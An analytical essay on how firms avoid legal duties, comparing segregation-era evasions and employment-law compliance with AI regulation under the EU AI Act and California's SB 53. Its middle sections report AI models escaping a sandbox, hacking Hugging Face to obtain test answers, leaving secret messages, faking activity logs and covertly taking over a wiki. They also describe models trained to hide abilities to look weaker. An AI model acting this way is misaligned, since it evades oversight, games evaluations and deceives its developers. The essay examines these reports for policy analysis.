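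In 1960, Virginia began giving families $125 towards private schooling for a child in elementary school and $150 for one in high school, and the county added $100. The county also gave residents a tax credit for donations to private schools. The grants were open to children of any race, but the county had no private school for Black children. White residents offered to set one up, but Black families refused because they wanted to keep fighting for desegregated public schools. Of the roughly 1,700 Black children who had lost their schools, some went to live with relatives elsewhere, but many had no formal education until a temporary free school opened in 1963.

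In *Griffin v. County School Board of Prince Edward County* (1964), the Supreme Court accepted that a state has wide discretion to treat its counties differently. But it found that Prince Edward had closed its public schools and supported private ones in their place "for one reason, and one reason only", which was to keep white and Black children apart. The district court could therefore forbid the grants and tax credits while the public schools were closed. It could also order the supervisors to levy taxes and reopen the schools, although two justices doubted that a federal court had that power. The schools reopened that autumn after being closed for five years.

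The county's motive was unusually easy to prove because the county had run public schools until it had to desegregate them, and then paid for much the same schooling in another way.

### Private academies and breakaway districts

Most counties kept their public schools open, but individual white families could leave them for private ones. According to the Supreme Court's *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), Mississippi had 17 private schools outside the Catholic system in 1963–64, with 2,362 pupils. By September 1970 it had 155, with about 42,000 pupils, nearly all of them white.

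Courts cut off public support for these academies piece by piece, and then barred the exclusion itself:

- 1969: A federal court struck down Mississippi's tuition grants.
- 1971: In *Green v. Connally*, a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that private schools that discriminated by race could not have tax exemptions. The Supreme Court confirmed this nationally in 1983.
- 1973: In *Norwood*, the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from lending free textbooks to pupils at such schools.
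- 1976: In *Runyon v. McCrary*, the Supreme Court ruled that private schools could not turn children away because they were Black.

The rulings before 1976 made exclusion more expensive but did not ban it. In *Runyon*, 12 years after *Griffin*, the justices reached private schools through an old general law, the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Even then, an academy could charge fees that few Black families could afford.

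A town could also leave its school district. Emporia, Virginia, sent its children to Greensville County's schools. In 1969, about two weeks after a federal judge ordered a desegregation plan for the whole county, the city announced that it would run its own schools. The combined system was 34% white. The split would have left the city's schools 48% white and the county's 28% white.

City leaders said they wanted better schools and more control over them, and the district judge called their motives mixed. In *Wright v. Council of the City of Emporia* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the city's split from the county school system because of its effect on desegregation, whatever the city's motive. The dissenters thought the change in racial mix was too small to justify overriding local control. On the same day, all nine justices blocked a more lopsided split in Scotland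 Neck, North Carolina, where the new district would have been 57% white in a county system that was 22% white.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues propose sorting the ways firms could avoid duties under the EU's AI Act into three tiers, based on how much of the law a firm escapes. A firm can stay outside the law's scope, fit itself into an exemption, or accept that the law applies and aim for a category with lighter duties.

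| Tier | How a firm might use it under the AI Act | Precedent outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Run the AI abroad and have a person there turn its output into a decision about Europeans | When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Exemptions | Label commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
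| Categories | Keep a model's training below the computing threshold | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced lighter environmental rules than a car |

The whaling precedent is stronger than the plant-breeding one. Plant breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU's rules, so some of them would have used it anyway. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. The judges compared the number of whales Japan killed with the programme's stated scientific aims. A regulator could examine an AI company's research claims in the same way.

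### Staying under the computing threshold

The AI laws use computing power to identify the most capable models, but a company can sometimes get similar capability with less computing power. One method is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold, and uses its answers to train a second model with 2 × 10^24. If regulators count only the second model's own training, the total is a fiftieth of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one. Yet the second model may do nearly as well as the first on many tests. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the first model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the second.

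A company could also spread training across many separate devices. Yew and colleagues suggest that this would make the total amount of training hard to measure and give the company a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the rule's threshold.

Small models are cheaper to run, so companies distil them whether or not a law gives them a reason to. A capable model below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of avoision. Evidence that a company cut short a planned training run because of the law would be stronger. California can still adjust which companies its law covers, and Ziosi and colleagues list this among the state's early choices.

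The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so a developer cannot always avoid the classification by using fewer training operations. This gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker. They could report only the benchmarks on which a model does badly, or train it to underperform. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions during official tests. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal, so it is a better precedent for evasion than for avoision.

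### Research, open source and internal use

The AI Act exempts AI that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could do its early work under this exemption, keep the findings secret and try to develop a product later. Datasets and models also tend to move from research teams into products, and a company that expects this can choose not to check for it.

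The Act's open-source exemption is less useful to frontier developers because it does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. Dunmore, the imaginary company that escaped a law on "selling" models by giving its model away, would still have to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties. A smaller developer could qualify for the exemption while contributing little to the public, for example by releasing a model that few people can afford to run, or by holding back the documentation and safety tools that make it usable.

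Frontier developers may gain more from the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, often with fewer safeguards than a product would have. The American state laws partly cover internal use. In the EU, however, the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

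### Adding a person to the decision

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy. A firm could therefore add a person who approves each of the program's recommendations and argue that the program decides nothing. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer" and point to a similar argument about American medical software, which can sometimes avoid regulation if a clinician reviews its output.

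People tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the reviewer may change the software's legal status without changing many decisions. Suppose a program rejects 950 of 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter has ten minutes to approve the list. The recruiter can overrule the program but has too little time to check its decisions. Records of how often reviewers overrule a program, and how long they spend on each case, would help to show whether the review is more than nominal. Courts had not interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and a judge might reject the argument that a reviewer changes the software's status, since the Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

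New York City already has a law whose coverage depends on how much a person contributes to a decision. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as cases where the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition, and publishes nothing if it decides that it does not.

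For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers might have had no such software, considered their software outside the law, or broken the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders could not tell which was true. Employers also had a reason to read the law narrowly, because a published audit that showed bias could help a rejected candidate sue.

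An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that the city was not checking compliance carefully enough. The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but that may be a poor measure of employers' compliance, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

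Other companies have since proposed similar limits on coverage. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has promoted AI policies that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Yew and colleagues note that Workday could then argue that the rules don't cover software that merely combines several signals for a recruiter.

### Google's Deep Think upgrade

A developer can also avoid a duty by treating a new model as a version of an old one. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

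The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

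The timing supports her suspicion but does not prove it. Comparing the two scores also exaggerates the upgrade, because one comes from a mode that thinks for longer and the other from the ordinary model. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think in November 2025. Still, a rise from 45.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase in performance, whatever the underlying model was. Google's promise was about what an update could do, so its first answer did not settle whether the promise applied.

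If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept the safety part of its promise. But the public had no results to examine that week, so it had to take Google's word that the upgrade was safe. The same question now arises under SB 53 because the law doesn't define "substantially modified".

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox had one connection to the outside, a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened next:

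1. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out of the sandbox.
2. They worked their way through the computers on OpenAI's research network and found one that was online.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents had joined the attack.

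According to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply was deception of the developer.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* examined the legal test for deception and found all three elements uncertain.

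The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public accounts whether the models had tried to hide it. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The case for deception is now stronger than it was when Snow spoke, more than two weeks before METR published its findings.

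KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only deception during a test designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking.

The episode must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest element to meet, because the hack did limited harm. But the law's list of catastrophic dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that escape their developer's control, and the hack involved both.

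Snow's answer was therefore defensible, but the wording did not require it. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often need a report to work out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, yet the law requires a report only if those things are already true.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the hack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal model was chiefly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If the duty to report applies only to models on the market, whether a company must report an attack could depend on which of its models were involved.

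A second incident shows why voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to report. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters finding cited by The Next Web. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage.

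### Who made the gap?

Prince Edward County used a gap in the law when it closed its schools, which it would not have done without the desegregation order. OpenAI, by contrast, would probably have run its hacking test the same way without SB 53, and nothing suggests that it arranged the incident to fall below the reporting threshold. Legislators left the gap in SB 53 when they tied most reporting requirements to death or injury. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

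New York City created the gap in its hiring law by defining the law's coverage narrowly, but an employer used that gap only if it changed its hiring process, or described the process differently, to stay outside the law. The published counts can't show how many employers did this. In Google's case, internal records showing which model Deep Think was running on and who decided that the old evaluations applied would settle most of the question.

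Companies can also help create the gaps that legislators leave. KQED reports that California's governor signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it to overcome the industry's objections. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, though neither KQED nor Mission Local reports that any company asked for the injury requirement. Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy, so they would not count a gap that a company lobbied for as avoision, even if it saved the company just as much.

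Once companies know about a gap that legislators left by accident, they can use it deliberately. Since the August hearing, every developer has known how the state interprets the reporting rule, so a company that stays silent after a similar hack will be relying on that interpretation.

The company might still face other laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices in general (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state is using a general law against conduct that the specific law didn't cover, as the Supreme Court did with private schools in *Runyon*. But the state can bring such a case only after it learns what happened, and that has been difficult. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of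 publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and by requiring stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It is unusual for a company that has just benefited from a gap in the rules to ask for stricter ones, but the change may also help OpenAI commercially. OpenAI says its new safeguards have come at "great cost", and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*).

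OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that it covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This fits the attack on Hugging Face well but probably not the German wiki incident, in which the agents took over a public website and stole nothing.

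## Who decides what an unclear rule means?

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers from discriminating by race or sex, but it didn't specify what a fair employer had to do. Employers worked out their own answers, and judges later accepted many of these as evidence of fairness. In *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2004) called this process "legal endogeneity". She meant that the organisations a law regulates help decide what it means.

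### From a vague law to an accepted practice

In Edelman's account, the process starts with the people who explain the law to managers. Few managers read statutes, so they rely on lawyers, consultants and personnel journals, and advisers who make the law sound threatening can sell more advice. Edelman and two colleagues checked one such warning, about how much juries award employees who sue over being fired in breach of an implied contract. Management journals repeatedly gave half a million dollars as a typical award, but the median award in California, one of the two states most sympathetic to these employees, was $93,750.

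Worried employers then look for a way to show that they take the law seriously. In the 1960s and 1970s they copied the government, writing anti-discrimination policies that resembled statutes, opening equal-opportunity offices that resembled public agencies, and setting up grievance procedures that resembled courts. The Act required none of this. Grievance procedures spread slowly for the first few years and then rapidly in the mid-1970s, as personnel professionals recommended them and employers copied one another. In time, many people came to think that having these structures meant complying with the law.

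Managers also reinterpreted the law when they applied it. Edelman and her colleagues found that the staff who handled discrimination complaints tended to treat them as personality clashes or bad management and offer counselling or a transfer. This often resolved the complaint but drew attention away from the employee's legal rights. In management journals, "diversity" first meant differences such as race and sex, but gradually came to include dress style and taste in food.

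Some employers deliberately created offices with no power, while others adopted a grievance procedure because respectable companies had one. Edelman's theory covers avoision, but it also covers firms that defeat a law's purpose while sincerely following what their profession considers good practice.

The last step takes place in court, where judges have to decide whether an employer meant to discriminate. They can't observe the motive, but they can easily see a written policy. Many federal judges have led large organisations or represented them as lawyers, so they may already see such policies as signs of good management.

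### A thousand court opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and practice. The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge used one of these as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

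Deference became more common over the period. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found that district court judges, who hear cases first, deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions from the same sample in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. They found no deference in the appeals courts before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions.

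In a 1984 case, a hospital said it had dismissed a Black employee as part of a workforce reduction, but he was the only person it dismissed. An appeals court overturned his victory, partly because he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". Federal officials showed similar trust when they accepted written assurances from school districts, and so did judges in Birmingham when they presumed that school board members would keep their oaths.

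Employees usually lost when judges deferred. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, after allowing for the type of case, the court and the employee's characteristics. An employee with an even chance of winning would therefore have about a one-in-four chance after one such deferral. The odds fell nearly as much when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, so employers benefited almost as much from structures that judges hadn't examined.

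These figures do not prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it also appeared when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. The researchers also recorded whether judges examined a policy, not whether it worked, so some of the employers who won may have treated their staff fairly.

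Judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the legal claim depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. An AI developer's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" is similarly hard to observe.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Courts did not always accept the employer's version of compliance. Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly restricted Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in any other department. On 2 July 1965, the day the Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring anyone it hired for a department other than Labor to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having finished high school.

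Neither requirement mentioned race, but in North Carolina 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a case involving another employer, 58% of white people had passed a set of tests that included the same two, compared with 6% of Black people.

The company had a good argument from the Act's wording, which allowed "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer did not design, intend or use to discriminate. Specialists had developed both tests, and the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The company also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school.

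In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. It said that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". If a requirement excluded Black workers, the employer had to show that the requirement was related to the job. Duke Power had never properly studied whether its requirements were related to the jobs, and white employees who had met neither requirement were doing the same jobs well.

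The Court also had to decide what "professionally developed" meant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Act, had said in 1966 that a test must measure the skills a particular job requires. The justices adopted that reading after checking it against the debates in Congress. Senator Clifford Case had opposed an earlier, looser draft of the clause because "discrimination could actually exist under the guise of compliance with the statute".

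*Griggs* made the employer's intentions much less important. Workers could compare how many Black and white applicants a rule excluded, and the company then had to justify the difference. An agency had also published an interpretation of the law before employers' habits could settle what it meant. But the ruling came more than five and a half years after Duke Power introduced the tests, and most later cases did not use its approach. In the deference study, 13% of the opinions involved a claim about a rule's unequal effects, while 85% involved a claim that the employer had treated someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

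### Which workplace measures worked?

Some of the structures that employers created did change who got jobs. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly that examined which measures increased the number of women and minority managers. Measures were effective when they set concrete goals and someone outside could hold the employer to account for meeting them. One example is an agreement with the federal office that oversees government contractors, with targets and dates for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minority staff did little, and may have harmed some of the people they were meant to help.

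An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, covering 1984 to 1989, found that neither equal-opportunity offices nor affirmative action plans significantly improved the representation of women or minorities, and that the plans had a negative effect for women. But organisations with such an office were more likely to start special recruitment programmes, which were associated with an increase in minority employees. An office could therefore help indirectly if its staff took specific steps such as these.

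The two studies seem to disagree about affirmative action plans, possibly because a plan an employer writes for itself differs from one with targets that a federal office can check. Edelman also notes that there was little enthusiasm for civil rights in the late 1980s, so the same plans might have achieved more in another decade.

*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, accepts much of her theory but argues that managers' reinterpretation of the law does not always harm equality. For example, fairer hiring can still advance equality when a company adopts it because a consultant calls it efficient.

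### Responsible AI inside companies

Technology companies have built similar structures for AI, including ethics guidelines, review processes and specialist teams. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft.

They found that staff had become more aware of the risks, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies used toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But many of the people responsible still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not suit the products they were building. Teams had begun to consult users and outside experts, though often with friction.

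This resembles the middle of Edelman's process, when employers had opened equal-opportunity offices but not necessarily given them authority. Deng and colleagues warn against treating their field's tools as "compliance artifacts" and urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedure. They also think companies may build expertise when they expect regulation, a benefit that a purely cynical account would leave out.

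The review is weaker evidence about whether any of this work makes products safer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. Interviewees may be wrong when they say their process works well, and may prevent some harm even when they say they lack support. Much of the research is also about topics like fairness and privacy, so it provides little evidence about how developers handle catastrophic risks.

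### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company classed as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These safeguards are for cases where the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, not where a criminal misuses it.

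In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in the framework. In its defence, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

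Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was unambiguous and that high capability in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense for safety, because a model that can find security flaws but soon loses track of its plans is less likely to do serious damage by itself. But if the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure, the company needs a rule for what to do when it doesn't know whether a model has that ability. OpenAI's reading let it release the model without meeting the stricter standard. A more cautious company would have applied the safeguards until a test could rule the ability out. That would also be closer to *Griggs*, where the employer had to justify its tests and could not rely on the lack of studies.

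The Hugging Face hack in July was the kind of behaviour that misalignment safeguards are supposed to prevent. It involved other models, though, and doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. OpenAI had drafted this framework, but no court was involved, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, judged whether the model met it and sold the model, while its critics could only publish their disagreement.

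SB 53 was already in force, but it does not fill this gap. If California's Attorney General sued, a judge might eventually interpret a disputed sentence. By then, customers could have been using the model for years, or the company could have replaced it several times. OpenAI has since named a different document as its framework under the law, so a ruling on the Preparedness Framework's wording might not settle the next dispute.

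The lack of a referee also makes honest ambiguity more harmful. If OpenAI really did draft the sentence badly, the company and its competitors would have learned from a quick ruling what to do next time. Instead, other developers have learned that a company can call its own wording ambiguous and release the model.

### How a code can come to stand for the law

Like the ban on discrimination, the EU AI Act's requirement for "state of the art" testing leaves much undefined. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, companies can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

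Gallagher argues that legislators built their rules around companies' voluntary safety frameworks because they needed the industry's cooperation to pass anything. The Code asks its signatories for a similar framework, and developers' documents have already converged. A company that meets a formal European standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If the people who write the standard start from what most companies already do, the industry's practice will become part of the official test.

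The phrase "state of the art" could speed this up. If every leading developer tested for biological risk with the same written exam, a regulator who wanted laboratory trials would have to argue that the best available method is one that no company uses. The developers would not need to agree to use the same exam, since each could copy the others.

Companies can also influence a law before legislators write it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They cite Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which the company said that the "nascency" of AI evaluation was a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early. In 2023 OpenAI had similarly urged the US government to focus on helping "nascent" evaluation practices mature.

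Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or that the companies were insincere. The science of testing AI models was immature, but its immaturity is also a reason for regulators to be sceptical when a company reports that its model has passed an evaluation.

Over three decades, American judges gradually came to treat grievance procedures as evidence of fairness, though no civil rights statute required it. The EU's legislators, by contrast, chose to give the Code a role. The AI Office can also use its powers to examine what a signatory's framework does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with Duke Power's tests.

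Whether it will do so is less certain. In the private talks that the AI Office prefers, the developer's staff will usually know more about the model than the officials. If the two sides agree on what counts as adequate testing, outsiders may never learn what they decided. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, published its reading of the testing clause about a year after the employment rules took effect, so workers could cite it in court and employers could see what the agency expected.

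## Did threatening to withhold money desegregate institutions?

Employees who accused an employer of breaking the Civil Rights Act of 1964 often had to prove their case in court. Title VI, another part of the Act, barred racial discrimination in any programme that received federal money. If the discrimination continued, federal officials could cut off the money without waiting for a lawsuit. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Title VI... One Year After* (1966) reports that Title VI affected almost 200 major programmes, with more than $18 billion to spend in the year to June 1966.

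Until then, the government had often paid for segregation. The Hill-Burton programme, which began helping to build hospitals in 1946, allowed separate facilities if a state's plan provided equally for each race. By the end of 1962, it had granted $37 million to 89 facilities that served only one race (Smith 1990, *Population Ecology and the Racial Integration of Hospitals and Nursing Homes*).

For schools, the threat became serious in 1965, when Congress created large grants for districts with many poor children. The median Southern district stood to gain about 20% of its existing spending if it complied with Title VI, according to Cascio and colleagues. It may have been essential that the civil rights law came first. Joseph Califano, an assistant to President Johnson, later said that nobody had foreseen how much federal money would follow, and that the civil rights bill would never have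 passed if it had come after the spending laws (quoted in Anderson, Charles and Rees 2020, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*).

### The federal guidelines

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) decided what a school district had to do to receive its grant. In 1965 it asked for one of three documents: a court's desegregation order, a voluntary plan, or a written assurance that the district had already desegregated or had pupils of only one race. HEW's guidelines then became stricter.

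| Year | What HEW expected of a district |
|---|---|
| 1965 | A court order, plan or assurance; in practice, a handful of Black pupils in white schools |
| 1966 | A larger share of Black pupils in desegregated schools than the year before, and at least some mixing of teachers |
| 1968 | A plan to eliminate racially identifiable schools by autumn 1969 at the latest |

The 1966 targets depended on how far a district had already desegregated. HEW expected a district with 8% or 9% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools to double that share, and one with 4% or 5% to triple it. Districts below 4% had to make a proportionally larger increase, and those at zero had to make a "substantial start". The least desegregated districts therefore had to raise their share fastest but could still end up far behind. For example, a district that went from 1% to 4% would have quadrupled its share but left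 96% of its Black pupils in all-Black schools.

A district under a court order to desegregate automatically counted as complying with the conditions for federal money, which gave reluctant school boards a way to avoid those conditions. In December 1966, a federal appeals court noted that some boards had sought "refuge in the federal courts" and that many of these "had not moved an inch toward desegregation". That year, the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6% in the median district without one.

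HEW also enforced its targets unevenly, partly because it lacked figures for Black enrolment. In South Carolina, every district that met the 1966 targets got its money on time, but HEW deferred payments to only about 28% of the districts that appeared to miss them. It had to send each case to the Justice Department, which acted only if the district's freedom-of-choice plan was also badly designed or local intimidation had made the choice meaningless. In Alabama, Governor George Wallace offered state money to districts that defied HEW and lost their grants. The threat was still real, because by autumn 1966 HEW had deferred or ended payments to about a fifth of Southern districts.

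### Choosing between money and segregation

Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, model a white school board that wants two things: more spending per pupil (*e*) and more segregation (*s*), which they measure as the share of Black pupils in all-Black schools. The board receives local revenue *l* and state revenue *m*. Segregation costs it λ*s*, because it has to run duplicate schools and bus routes and may have to fight lawsuits. It receives the federal grant *f* only if segregation is no higher than a threshold *T*:

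- If *s* is at or below *T*, the board can spend *e* = *l* + *m* + *f* − λ*s*.
- If *s* is above *T*, it can spend *e* = *l* + *m* − λ*s*.

The board's budget therefore jumps by the full amount of the grant when segregation falls to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and a fully segregated board would give up $300 per pupil to avoid going from 100% to 95%. It will refuse a grant of $150 per pupil and accept one of $500. If it accepts, it will probably stop at 95%, because desegregating further would bring in no more federal money. A board already below the threshold might use some of the grant to pay for more segregation.

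Testing this model is difficult because the districts with the largest grants were also the poorest, and their attitudes to segregation may have differed from those of other districts. The grant formula makes it possible to compare equally poor districts with different amounts at stake. It multiplied the number of poor children in a district by half the state's average spending per pupil, so two such districts in different states could receive different grants. This example uses invented spending and poverty figures.

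| | State spending $1,200 per pupil | State spending $2,000 per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Richer district, 20% of children poor | $120 grant per pupil | $200 |
| Poorer district, 50% of children poor | $300 | $500 |
| Difference | $180 | $300 |

If money changed boards' behaviour, poorer districts should have desegregated more, relative to richer ones, in high-spending states than in low-spending ones. Cascio and colleagues made this comparison for 916 districts in ten Southern states, none of them under court order in 1964. They assumed that nothing else made the desegregation gap between rich and poor districts vary with state spending. That assumption could fail if, for example, Mississippi put more pressure on its poor districts than Florida did. It is somewhat more plausible because the size of a district's later grant did not predict how much the district had desegregated by 1964.

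These are their estimates for the 1966–67 school year, in 2007 dollars:

| Outcome | Effect of each extra $100 per pupil |
|---|---|
| Less than 2% of Black pupils in desegregated schools | 8.4 percentage points less likely |
| 2% to 6% in desegregated schools | 12.9 points more likely |
| Any higher band | No clear effect |
| At least one Black teacher working with white teachers | 6.7 points more likely, but statistically uncertain |
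| District under court order | 6.6 points less likely |

Boards with more money at stake moved from token desegregation into the next band, as the model predicts. The larger grants had no detectable effect on the average share of Black pupils in desegregated schools. If $100 raised that share from roughly 1% to roughly 4% in about 8% of districts, the average would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for the study to detect.

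The average grant was $277 per pupil, enough to reduce the chance of token desegregation by about 23 percentage points. Between 1964 and 1966, the share of these districts with only token desegregation or none fell from 95% to 31%, a drop of 64 points. The grants therefore account for about 36% of the change. Boards were under other pressures, since the Justice Department could now sue them and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 was bringing more Black voters to the polls. Some districts, mostly small ones with few Black pupils, went well past HEW's targets.

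The grants also reduced the number of districts that needed a court order. Each extra $100 at stake in 1966 made a court order about 9 percentage points less likely in 1968 and 10 points less likely in 1970, though the effect faded by 1972. Districts with larger early grants were no more desegregated than others in any of those years, so the money seems to have brought them to the same level of desegregation with fewer lawsuits.

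These comparisons leave out any effect the funding threat had equally on all districts. They also can't measure the effect of the much tougher 1968 guidelines, because Congress changed the grant formula in 1967 and removed the differences between states that the method relies on. The Nixon administration then stopped withholding funds, so the strictest version of the policy had little time to work.

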